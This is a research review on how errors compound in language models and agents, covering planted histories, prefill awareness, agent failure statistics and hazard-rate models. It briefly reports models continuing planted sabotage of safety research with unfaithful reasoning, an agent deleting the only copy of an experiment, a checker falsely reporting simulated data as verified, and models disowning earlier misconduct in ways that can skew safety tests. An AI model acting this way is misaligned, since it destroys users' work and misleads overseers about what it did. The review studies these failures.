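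The tasks also differ in how an earlier mistake can enter the next answer. Each turn of the sum is a new question, so the earlier totals are not candidate answers to it, whereas a failed draft answers the same question and usually includes plausible steps leading up to that answer. The in-context learning explanation from the previous section fits this difference well. If errors spread because the history looks like the work of an error-prone writer, a model that works out each step afresh should be unlikely to imitate that writer. On a hard problem, though, working afresh includes looking for an approach, and the model may take the one in the failed draft.

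Wrong answers without an argument also misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the faulty reasoning in a draft may add to the harm but is not required for it. No published test appears to vary the presence of an argument and the type of follow-up question separately in the same thinking model. Such a test could use one set of problems, plant wrong answers with and without full arguments, and then ask either the same question again or a new one that builds on it.

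The removal of old reasoning cannot explain the difference, because both groups removed it. Removal may matter more within a single response, where thinking models try ideas and abandon them, but nothing deletes the abandoned ones before the response ends. Cheng and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that failed branches in a long chain of thought bias what the model tries next. If so, a thinking model's own mistakes can affect the rest of its response even when its prompt contains no errors.

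### Whether it matters who made the error

Self-conditioning is by definition about a model's own errors, but most of these experiments used errors from elsewhere, which evidently mislead models too. GPT-OSS-20B wasn't one of the three models that supplied drafts, so its large losses in the main test all came from other models' mistakes. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B lost 23.8 points with one of the drafts in the prompt and Qwen3-8B lost 25.0, though of the two only Qwen3-32B had supplied any drafts.

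It could still matter who *appears* to be the author. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn and let the model go on from there. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to flawed solutions of math problems. Tsui measured the difference as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's own turn}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

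A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's, but 28% of the time when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 65%. This is close to the 64.5% average Tsui found for 14 open models that answered without thinking first. These models often failed to correct their own errors even though they could correct the same errors from a user.

In thinking models the blind spot was small, and in some cases slightly negative. For example, a version of Llama 70B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 solved 91.6% of school math problems after an error in its own turn and 88.9% after the same error in the user's message. The model was facing the same problem again after a full wrong argument, and it mostly recovered. The contrast with contextual drag is most likely due to the difficulty of the problems, since Cheng and colleagues deliberately picked ones that strong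 models often failed.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Examples written by people, or modeled on what people write, seldom contain a mistake followed by a correction. In several standard collections, the typical example had no words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by thinking models, the typical example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B recovered from errors in its own turn 4.5% of the time, which rose to 79.3% when "Wait" was added. With thinking on, it recovered 89.4% of the time. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

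The comparison changes more than the apparent author, because the model begins a new reply when the error is in the user's message but continues an existing one when the error is in its own turn. Tsui therefore claims only that the error's role in the conversation matters, not that authorship does. The headline figure also depends on planted errors. When Tsui moved errors that models had really made into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

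Nam and colleagues found a difference in the same direction for opinions. On controversial claims where a model usually took one side, it switched in 28% of tries when an earlier reply attributed to it took the other side, in 18% when the user did, and in fewer than 5% when neither did. On programming problems the order was reversed. A user's faulty suggestion reduced accuracy by 45%, while the same kind of mistake in five assistant turns reduced it by 36%. So models are not always influenced more by their own words than by a user's.

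All these tests assume that a model mistakes planted text for its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They chose questions that a model always answered the same way, planted text that argued for the other option, and later asked the model whether anyone had inserted text into its replies. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed the planted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was placed, and never wrongly flagged its real replies. With more explicit prompting, it detected 95% of the passages planted in its reasoning.

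Whether Opus 4.5 noticed planted text was largely separate from whether it resisted it. The model often went back to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign, and sometimes it identified the text and went along with it anyway. It was more likely to detect text in an unfamiliar style and more likely to resist text that conflicted with its preferences. A planted total in a running sum has almost no style, so detection probably had little effect on that experiment. Detection is a bigger concern for experiments that plant whole arguments or long agent runs.

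Whether an attempt succeeded also affects whether models identify it as their own. When Wang and colleagues showed models recorded attempts at programming tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to identify the successful ones as their own. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled nearly all the attempts as not its own, including most of its own successful ones. A model that labels a failed attempt as someone else's may be responding to the failure rather than recognizing another writer.

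### Continuing a run that has already gone wrong

Developers use planted histories to test for misconduct as well as mistakes. They start a model partway through a run in which the assistant has already done something harmful, and see whether the model continues. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, includes such a test. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a LessWrong post, the history contained small actions that compromised safety research. Mythos Preview continued them more often than earlier models did. Its written reasoning also became a less faithful account of its actions, and this decline was much larger than in Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models.

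This result is a reason not to assume that newer thinking models are unaffected by their own earlier mistakes. It doesn't measure the size of that effect, because all the models compared start from the same bad history. Measuring it would require knowing how often each model does such things from a clean start.

Prefill awareness also complicates these tests. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 runs that began with serious misconduct, and in 88% of cases it said afterward that the earlier messages were not its own. A model that stops because it recognizes that it didn't write the earlier messages might still continue misconduct it had begun itself, so the test could make it look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues had no comparable misconduct that the model had really committed, so they could not tell whether it recognized that the messages weren't its own or tends to disown bad behavior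 in general. When they only asked models to continue altered conversations, the models almost never remarked on the changes.

The way a prompt presents earlier misconduct can matter more than the misconduct itself. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put examples of harmful answers into the context and measured how often a model then gave misaligned answers to other questions. When the examples appeared as a log of an assistant's replies, the rate was 3.9%, rising to 52.3% with an added instruction to continue in the same style. When the same material appeared as documents, the instruction raised the rate from 0% to 68.0%. Harmless examples with the same instruction produced no misaligned answers, so the high rates required both the harmful content and the instruction.

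Presenting the harmful examples as negative ones, or as someone else's case, kept the rate at zero. A warning label on a failed math draft did not work as reliably. A model can usually avoid a behavior once it knows which one to avoid, whereas correcting a math draft also requires finding the right solution. An agent's record of its own actions falls somewhere between a neutral log and an explicit invitation to continue, because the software gives the model its earlier actions so that it will continue from them.

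## What follows the first mistake in recorded agent runs

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose which errors a model saw. Agents at work make their own errors, which can change files and data as well as the record the agent reads. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) describes a typical case. An agent running on GPT-5 had to build a website inside a folder tracked by the version-control program git. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong place. No error message appeared until step 23, when git reported that the agent wasn't in a repository.

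Most of the steps in between would have been sensible if the agent had been in the right folder. The record shows how one mistake affected many later steps, but not whether the agent also became more likely to make new mistakes. To find out, researchers have studied large collections of runs in which people labeled each step.

### How annotators defined a mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 recorded agent runs. Of these, 1,851 came from Terminal-Bench, where an agent types commands into a Linux terminal (the paper calls these tasks "computer use"), and 565 from SWE-bench, where it fixes reported problems in real software. The other 102 came from BixBench, a set of biological data analyses. Most of the agents ran on models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

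A step counts as a mistake if the agent commits to a decision that changes something (rather than only reading), the decision is wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and it leads away from any path that could still solve the task. Taken literally, the last condition would rule out recovery, but many runs with a labeled mistake went on to succeed, so the annotators must have applied it more loosely.

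Two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa for their agreement on the exact step was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rahman and colleagues released 1,423 of the runs, with 44,341 labeled steps, as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

Of the 2,518 runs, 1,122 contained a first mistake, and agents still solved the task in 343 of them. Another 588 runs failed even though the annotators found no single step to blame. These runs make up 43% of all failures, and the recovery figures exclude them.

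### Recovery in software and in the terminal

After a first mistake, agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs. A language model reviewed the agents' later reasoning and found no acknowledgement of the mistake in 38.5% of runs. In 72.6%, the agents kept acting or declared the task finished without correcting it. Rahman and colleagues call the combination of failing the task, not acknowledging the mistake and not correcting it a "failure signature", but all three occurred together in only 13.7% of runs. If they were independent, they would occur together in about 19%.

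| | Software (SWE-bench) | Computer use (Terminal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 565 | 1,851 |
| Runs with a labeled mistake | 259 | 829 |
| Solved after a first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Stickiness ratio | 13.7 | 10.9 |

The overall recovery rate is low mainly because the sample contains more than three times as many flawed terminal runs as flawed software runs.

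Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of task to feedback. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, but they could learn from a failing test or an error trace that the code didn't work, and use a passing test to confirm the repair. An agent can fix code this way without recognizing which earlier decision was wrong. Terminal agents usually noticed that something had gone wrong, but had less feedback for checking a fix. Within each kind of task, recovery rates differed by at most 2 percentage points between agents that noticed their mistake and those that didn't.

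Going by the published percentages, software agents succeeded in about 78% of runs with no labeled mistake, only about 6 points more than in runs with one. Terminal agents succeeded in only about half of their runs without a labeled mistake, so their tasks were harder to begin with, which accounts for part of the gap in recovery. Either good feedback or milder mistakes could explain why mistakes lowered the software agents' success so little. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery "directional" because these rest on smaller samples than the rest of the paper.

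"Recovery" here means only that the run passed its final test. In one passing run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

### The stickiness ratio

The last row of the table measures how strongly wrong steps cluster:

$$\text{stickiness ratio} = \frac{P(\text{step wrong} \mid \text{previous step wrong})}{P(\text{step wrong} \mid \text{previous step correct})}$$

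In these runs, a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. Even so, software agents followed a wrong step with a correct one about 60% of the time.

These ratios include mistakes that follow from earlier ones, so an agent that faithfully carries out a bad plan can be marked wrong at every step. They therefore aren't comparable to the fall in accuracy in the running-sum experiment, which counted only new slips. Two language models judged whether each mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one, and in both sets of labels the share of new mistakes fell as runs went on. In the main judge's labels, it fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. The two judges agreed only moderately on this distinction (kappa = 0.64).

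The way annotators found the mistakes may also have raised the ratio. Many of the software and terminal labels come from *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026). For each failed run, its annotators started from the failing test, found the step that had produced the error, and traced the earlier decisions that had led to it back to the start of the chain. Searching along a causal chain tends to turn up mistakes that look connected. The annotators also marked ambiguous steps as incorrect, and Li and colleagues favored long runs with "clear failure cascades" when choosing runs for their benchmark. Rahman and colleagues checked and standardized the labels, but that cannot fully undo the effects of the search method or the selection.

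Rahman and colleagues also report that about 84% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step labeled correct, which they call silent failure. About half of these runs had no labeled mistake, so their last step counted as correct by default. The figure therefore partly reflects failures that the annotators could not trace to any step.

### Early faults and unused evidence

Better feedback should help if errors persist because agents never see a reason to doubt themselves, but it would help less if agents ignore the reasons they already have. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for such reasons in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide up a task and message each other. Most of the tasks were questions that required web searches or calculations.

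The error that led to failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. No agent acted on that evidence in 60 of those 68 runs. In 41 of them, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

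Detecting a problem did not help much either. An agent, a tool or a checker flagged one in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent stuck in a loop made a new plan based on the same false belief as the old one, so the loop returned in another form. This resembles contextual drag, in which models reject a failed draft and then write something similar.

Part of this result follows from the method, however. For each run, Wang and colleagues recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. This definition excludes faults that an agent fully repaired, and the sample contained no successful runs, so the study cannot show how often agents do use contrary evidence. Also, about half of the runs from one system ended when a content filter blocked a model call and the surrounding software printed an answer that no agent had given.

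The language model Claude did all the annotation, with one instance reading each run. Wang and colleagues don't report checking whether it agreed with human annotators following the same instructions, but they did compare its results with existing human labels of the "decisive" step in 88 runs. Claude's starting point matched that step in 45% of runs and was within one step of it in 59%. The two labels are defined slightly differently, so they need not match. Caution is still warranted, because Rahman and colleagues found that even the best of six language models located the first mistake in fewer than a third of software and terminal runs. Each step Claude cited can be checked against the record, but its judgment that an agent should have acted on some piece of evidence is harder to verify.

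Zhao and colleagues studied 1,794 terminal runs, 1,184 of which failed. Claude drafted the labels, and people checked every one. In the failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7, and the median run had 27 steps. Agents also made errors in 71% of the successful runs but recovered from them. By Rahman and colleagues' figures, only 23% of solved terminal runs contained mistakes, which shows how much such rates depend on what counts as an error.

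Visible signs of error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed runs. Agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs but in only 37% of the failed ones. The comparison is somewhat biased against the failed runs, because it counts only responses made before the error became unrecoverable. That point came around step 12 in the median failed run, and the first visible sign came around step 16. Many of these agents probably received no visible sign until it was too late to recover.

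An earlier error can also give an agent useful information. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors within the same runs and found that agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors. They recovered from 76.0% of those that were the same type as the earlier error and 47.5% of those that were a different type. The paper suggests that agents reuse a correction that worked before. Some types of error may also be easy to fix every time they occur.

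### An estimate for three agent benchmarks

Sinha and colleagues checked whether the effect they had found in running sums also appeared in agents. They used existing notes on failed runs from three benchmarks: GAIA, whose questions require tools such as web search; ALFWorld, which sets household tasks in a text-based world; and WebShop, a simulated online store. They estimated that roughly 20% of the failures in GAIA, 48% in ALFWorld and 33% in WebShop resembled self-conditioning.

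Sinha and colleagues used a loose method. They read the notes and picked out failures that the notes attributed to the agent repeatedly making the same mistakes. They also included categories such as an inefficient plan or a misjudgment of progress, where these seemed to stem from the agent's earlier output. One WebShop note describes an agent endlessly rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. That agent may have been copying its own failed searches, or it may have had no better idea. Nobody tested this by giving it a history without the failed searches. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging which steps are correct in these tasks is subjective, and they give this as a reason for running controlled experiments. Their percentages are best read as the share of failures in which self-conditioning might have played a part.

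### Why errors cluster

Wrong steps can follow one another for at least three reasons:

- **Error text in the context.** This is self-conditioning, the effect that researchers tested with planted errors.
- **A damaged environment.** An agent that deletes a configuration file will see later commands fail even if it forgets having deleted it.
- **A hard task.** The agent lacks some knowledge or skill that the task keeps requiring, so it errs often from beginning to end.

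Hard tasks can produce a high stickiness ratio even when no error influences another. Suppose that all runs are equally long, that agents err at 1% of steps in 90% of runs and at 60% of steps in the other 10%, and that steps within each run are independent. The ratio would still be high because most errors would occur in the error-prone runs, where the next step is also likely to be an error.

Overall, 6.9% of steps are wrong, and 87% of those wrong steps come from the bad runs. An observer who sees a wrong step is therefore probably looking at a bad run, and the next step will be wrong with a probability of

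$$0.87 \times 0.60 + 0.13 \times 0.01 \approx 0.52$$

After a correct step, the chance of being in a bad run is only 4.3%, and the next step is wrong with a probability of

$$0.043 \times 0.60 + 0.957 \times 0.01 \approx 0.035$$

The stickiness ratio is about 15, slightly higher than either ratio in the recorded runs.

The example is hypothetical, but the mix of runs does affect the ratio in the recorded data. More than half of the software and terminal runs had no labeled mistake, and the published step counts indicate that the comparison includes their correct steps. Without these runs, the ratio would fall to roughly 5 for both kinds of task, assuming that runs with a mistake are about as long as the failed runs in TRAVERSE. That figure is too low as a measure of influence, because selecting runs that contain an error raises the apparent error rate after correct steps. A better check would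 be to shuffle the steps within each run and recalculate the ratio. Any clustering that remained would come from differences between runs. Rahman and colleagues report no such test, and even if the original order showed more clustering than the shuffled order, the excess could come from a hard stretch within a run.

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) present evidence that task difficulty matters a great deal in predicting whether a run will fail. They used collections in which the same agent had tried the same tasks several times. They scored each predictor by how often it rated a failed run as riskier than a successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. A predictor that used only the agent's failure rate on each task, and no information from the run itself, scored 0.945. It scored exactly 0.5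 when comparing runs of the same task, because it gave them all the same rating.

Predictors that did read the run were much worse at telling failed from successful attempts at the same task. For agents running on Llama 3 models, they scored 0.54 after five turns and 0.65 after twenty. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much newer model, they stayed at about 0.5 for all twenty turns. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues gave these predictors signs of trouble such as error words and repetition, which should have helped more if early trouble often led to failure. But the signs were crude, and many serious mistakes, such as entering the wrong folder, leave no error message.

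To separate the effect of error text from that of a damaged environment, a researcher has to change one while keeping the other fixed. Invalid commands make this possible because they often leave the environment unchanged and add only the failed attempt and an error message to the context. In ordinary ALFWorld runs reported in *The Cost of Failure* (2026), Qwen3-8B succeeded less often when errors filled more of its context, but harder tasks could explain that. The paper therefore inserted invalid commands and their error messages into some histories and compared each run with a matched run whose history was unchanged. In one version of the test, the added errors lowered success by about 6 percentage points. This suggests that error text alone can harm an agent's performance, although the drop is far too small to account for most of the failures described above.

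Pakhomov and colleagues had agents continue runs in AppWorld, a benchmark set in simulated everyday apps, after an action that either had or had not taken effect. In each case, they changed only whether the record reported success or failure. When the action had taken effect, reporting success instead of failure raised the share of completed tasks from 38% to 49%. When it had not, reporting success lowered the share from 45% to 28%, because it hid a problem that the agent still needed to fix.

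## Does a small error rate doom long outputs?

The best-known argument against long outputs doesn't depend on one error leading to another. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put it on a slide for a lecture at Harvard in March 2024. LeCun (2024) drew a tree of all possible token sequences, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. If each new token has a probability *e* of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

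$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If *e* is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000. LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. He repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025 (PPC Land, *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*). In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that large language models are not the future of AI (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

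### Three premises

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions behind it, which are that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that no error can be repaired.

Independence matters less than it seems to. Let *λ*ₜ be the hazard at step *t*, which is the chance of a first error there if there has been none so far. The chance of getting through *n* steps without an error is then exactly

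$$(1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_n)$$

This is the chain rule again, and it holds whether or not the errors are independent. It reduces to LeCun's formula when every hazard equals *e*. If the hazard falls fast enough, the product shrinks much more slowly. For example, if the hazard is 1% at the first token, 1/2% at the second, 1/3% at the third and so on, a million-token text would have about an 87% chance of containing no errors.

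Self-conditioning does not affect this product, because each hazard is the probability of an error given that the text so far contains none. Later errors matter only if an output can still be acceptable after the first one, and LeCun's formula assumes it can't.

Whether an error ruins an output depends partly on what counts as correct. If a model writes 12, then corrects this to 11 and continues, a strict reader will call the text wrong, but a user who only wants the final total will not. The formula still works for that user if *e* is the chance of an error that the model never repairs. That rate may be far lower than the overall error rate, and it depends on how well the model checks its work.

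### How far a given accuracy reaches

Sinha and colleagues, who ran the running-sum experiment, turned the formula around to ask how long a task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and nothing gets repaired, a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Setting this equal to a target success rate *s* and solving for *n* gives the horizon:

$$H(s) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

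If each step is independently correct 99% of the time, a model has even odds of completing ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69, steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, the number rises to about 693.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

In the table, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing only 69 steps. Raising its accuracy by 0.9 points makes the task ten times as long at the same odds, though a test of single steps would hardly show the improvement. When errors are rare, the horizon is nearly proportional to 1/(1 − *p*), so halving the error rate roughly doubles it. A fixed error rate does put long tasks out of reach, but the formula doesn't assume that the rate stays the same from one model to the next.

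### Errors at a few decision points

One reply is that most tokens carry almost no risk. After "the United States of", nearly any model will write "America". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore split a text into *k* key tokens, whose correctness depends on distant context or general knowledge, and *n* − *k* others:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

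In one measurement, about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. If only those tokens can go wrong, each with a 1% chance, a 1,000-token text is correct 40% of the time, compared with once in 23,000 if every token can go wrong. But if the share of such tokens is 9% at any length, the chance of a correct text still falls exponentially, reaching 50% at about 770 tokens instead of 69.

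Accuracy avoids exponential decline only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Suppose the number of key tokens, *k*, grows logarithmically with the text's length in tokens, *n*, as *k* = 10 ln *n*. A text of 1,000 tokens then has 69 key tokens and is correct half the time, while one of a million tokens has 138 and is correct a quarter of the time. If *k* stops growing, extra length no longer lowers accuracy once the model has made its key decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues think this plausible because even a book-length argument needs a limited number of critical choices.

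There is little evidence that *k*, the number of key tokens, grows slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues also describe the share of key tokens as small and stable, and a stable share means that *k* grows in proportion to the text. They cite systems that compress the context by 99% with little loss of accuracy, but a model that can work from a short record of what it has read may still make many risky choices when it writes. The other tokens also have to be almost error-free, since an error rate of 1 in 10,000 among them would spoil nearly two thirds of 10,000-token texts. The paper synthesizes other people's findings, and nobody has yet measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

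### Errors that a model can repair

A stronger reply is that models can recover from errors. Models that reason in writing often reach a wrong interim answer and then correct it, an observation Arbuzov and colleagues credit to the essayist Gwern. The chance that the final answer is right can therefore rise as the text gets longer, which would be impossible if every error were permanent.

Wang and colleagues, who traced errors through 95 failed multi-agent runs, give a simple model of this in the same paper from 2026. A run is in one of three states: clean, contaminated by an error, or failed for good. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability *q*. A contaminated run returns to the clean state with probability *r*, fails with probability *b*, and otherwise stays contaminated. A failed run stays failed. If *c*ₜ and *x*ₜ are the chances of being clean and contaminated after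 *t* steps,

$$c_{t+1} = (1-q)\,c_t + r\,x_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = q\,c_t + (1-r-b)\,x_t$$

Wang and colleagues chose *q* = 3% and *b* = 5% as illustrations and compared different repair rates. The table includes their cases for *r* = 0% and *r* = 25%. The other rows follow from the same equations.

| Repair *r* | Failure *b* | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps | Not failed after 1,000 steps |
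|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 11% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 5% | 44% | 36% | 0.02% |
| 25% | 5% | 64% | 58% | 1% |
| 25% | 0.5% | 95% | 85% | 59% |
| 25% | 0 | 100% | 89% | 100% |

An error is repaired with probability *r*/(*r* + *b*), which is five in six for *r* = 25% and *b* = 5%. An error enters a clean run at 3% of steps, but only one error in six is fatal, so the run fails at roughly 0.5% of steps. Survival still falls exponentially as the run gets longer, and almost no runs survive 1,000 steps. The exponential decline disappears only if *b* is zero. The run is then clean 89% of the time at any length, because errors enter and leave at the same rate.

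The answer therefore depends on how often errors become irreversible, which differs between kinds of work. In the recorded runs described in the previous section, agents recovered from a mistake far more often in software tasks than in terminal tasks. Those recovery rates cover whole runs, so they don't give per-step values of *r* and *b*. The stickiness ratio doesn't give them either, because an agent can take a correct step without repairing the earlier mistake.

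In this model, self-conditioning would make a contaminated run slower to recover or more likely to fail. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a more direct effect, in which every earlier error adds to the chance of the next one. If the error rate is *q̄* when all earlier steps are correct, and *c* measures the influence of earlier errors, the rate at step *t* is approximately

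$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With *q̄* at 0.1% and *c* at 0.05, the error rate reaches 1.1% at step 50 and 12.5% at step 100. The paper offers this only as an intuition and does not fit it to data. It also assumes that errors never leave the context or lose their influence. If that holds, even a weak effect could make a very accurate model unreliable within a hundred steps.

### A half-life for agents

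The assumption of a constant hazard can be tested on agents with data from METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do. Its 2025 study by Kwa and colleagues covered 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and rated each by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had been doubling about every seven months.

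The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation in his essay *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-day tasks would complete a quarter of its two-day tasks.

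On this account, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes, about 0.25 times its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where the same rule predicts 6%.

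Ord changed his mind in February 2026. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains, Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter than exponential decay:

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-(t/a)^{\kappa}\right)$$

Here *S*(*t*) is the success rate on tasks of length *t*, *a* sets the scale, and *κ* is the shape. The hazard is constant if *κ* is 1, rises if *κ* is above 1, and falls if *κ* is below 1. Hamilton found a *κ* below 1 for every model, with most around 0.6, and a *κ* of about 0.37 for people. The table below shows what these values imply for a worker with a 50% horizon of one hour.

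| Task length | Constant hazard (*κ* = 1) | Typical agent (*κ* = 0.6) | People (*κ* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A lower shape parameter means more success on long tasks and less on short ones. The difference is very large when a user needs high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the 99% horizon is about nine minutes with a constant hazard and about half a minute with a shape of 0.6. Ord notes that the log-logistic curve, which METR uses, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. The data don't show which curve is right at such high reliability.

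### How different tasks imitate a falling hazard

Because the curves compare different tasks, a falling hazard does not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a long output. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The pooled success rates on tasks of 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes are then 75%, 62%, 55% and 52%. It looks as if 25% of runs fail in the first 10 minutes and only 6% of those still going fail in the last 10. The average hazard falls only because hardly any hard 40-minute tasks are solved, so almost all the remaining successes come from easy tasks.

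Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote about people of different ability. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out how far it goes. In Zhao's model, an agent solves task *i* of length *t* with probability

$$p_i = \exp\left(-Z_i\,(t/a)^{k}\right)$$

where *Zᵢ* stands for the difficulty of the task, which varies from task to task but does not depend on its length, and *k* is the shape of the hazard within a task. Zhao proved that if the pooled success rates follow a Weibull curve with shape *κ*, the shape within tasks can be any number from *κ* upward. METR's log-logistic curves have a slope parameter that sets the same kind of lower limit.

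A fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls within tasks (*k* = 0.6), stays constant (*k* = 1) or rises steeply (*k* = 2). More data of the same kind would not distinguish between these cases, because each can reproduce the curve exactly. The fits by Hamilton and Ord do not show that the hazard falls as an agent works through a task, and Ord's original curve did not show that it stays constant.

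If two runs of the same task usually succeed or fail together, the variation lies mostly between tasks. In Zhao's model, the chance that both runs solve a task of length *t* equals the chance that a single run solves one of length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*. With a constant hazard (*k* = 1), two successes on a 30-minute task are as likely as one on a 60-minute task. With *k* = 2, they are as likely as one on a task of about 42 minutes.

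Zhao applied this to METR's records, comparing runs launched at different times so that a shared technical fault would not make them look alike. In METR's older data set, all five leading models had a shape above 1, which suggests a rising hazard. In the newer one, three of the five models with enough such runs did. When Zhao pooled all pairs of runs in the newer data and used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The evidence leans toward a rising hazard but depends on which tasks are included.

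Inferring the hazard within tasks from these results also requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task of that part's length. METR's records cannot confirm this because they include only whether each run succeeded in the end. If long tasks are harder from the beginning, success falls more steeply with length, and a constant hazard can look like a rising one.

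### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested the prefix assumption with a task in which every step can be checked. The prompt gives a starting number and two lists of coefficients, *a* and *b*, and the model has to compute

$$x_k = a_k\,x_{k-1} + b_k$$

for each step up to the last. All values stay between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic is easy throughout. A 24-step task is exactly the first half of a 48-step task, with the same starting number and coefficients. In each experiment, Zhao gave a model 100 such tasks at both lengths, eight times each, and compared how often it got the shared steps right.

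Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the 24-step version. In the 48-step version, it got the same 24 steps right in 573 runs, a fall of 15.5 percentage points. Three further comparisons with new tasks gave falls of 14.0, 12.8 and 9.5 points. gpt-oss-20b needed longer tasks before it made enough mistakes, and its share of runs with the first 48 steps correct fell by 31.5 points when the task had 96 steps. These falls are averages, and individual tasks varied. In the first experiment, 65 tasks went worse at the longer length, 17 went better and 18 showed no difference.

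A longer task has longer lists in the prompt and also requires the model to write more values. To separate these effects, Zhao added versions with long lists that asked for only the first half of the values, and versions with short lists and the same extra instruction. This splits the total into three parts.

| Source of the fall in accuracy on the shared steps | Qwen3-8B, points | gpt-oss-20b, points |
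|---|---|---|
| Instruction to give only the first values | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Longer lists in the prompt | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More values to write (and no such instruction) | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

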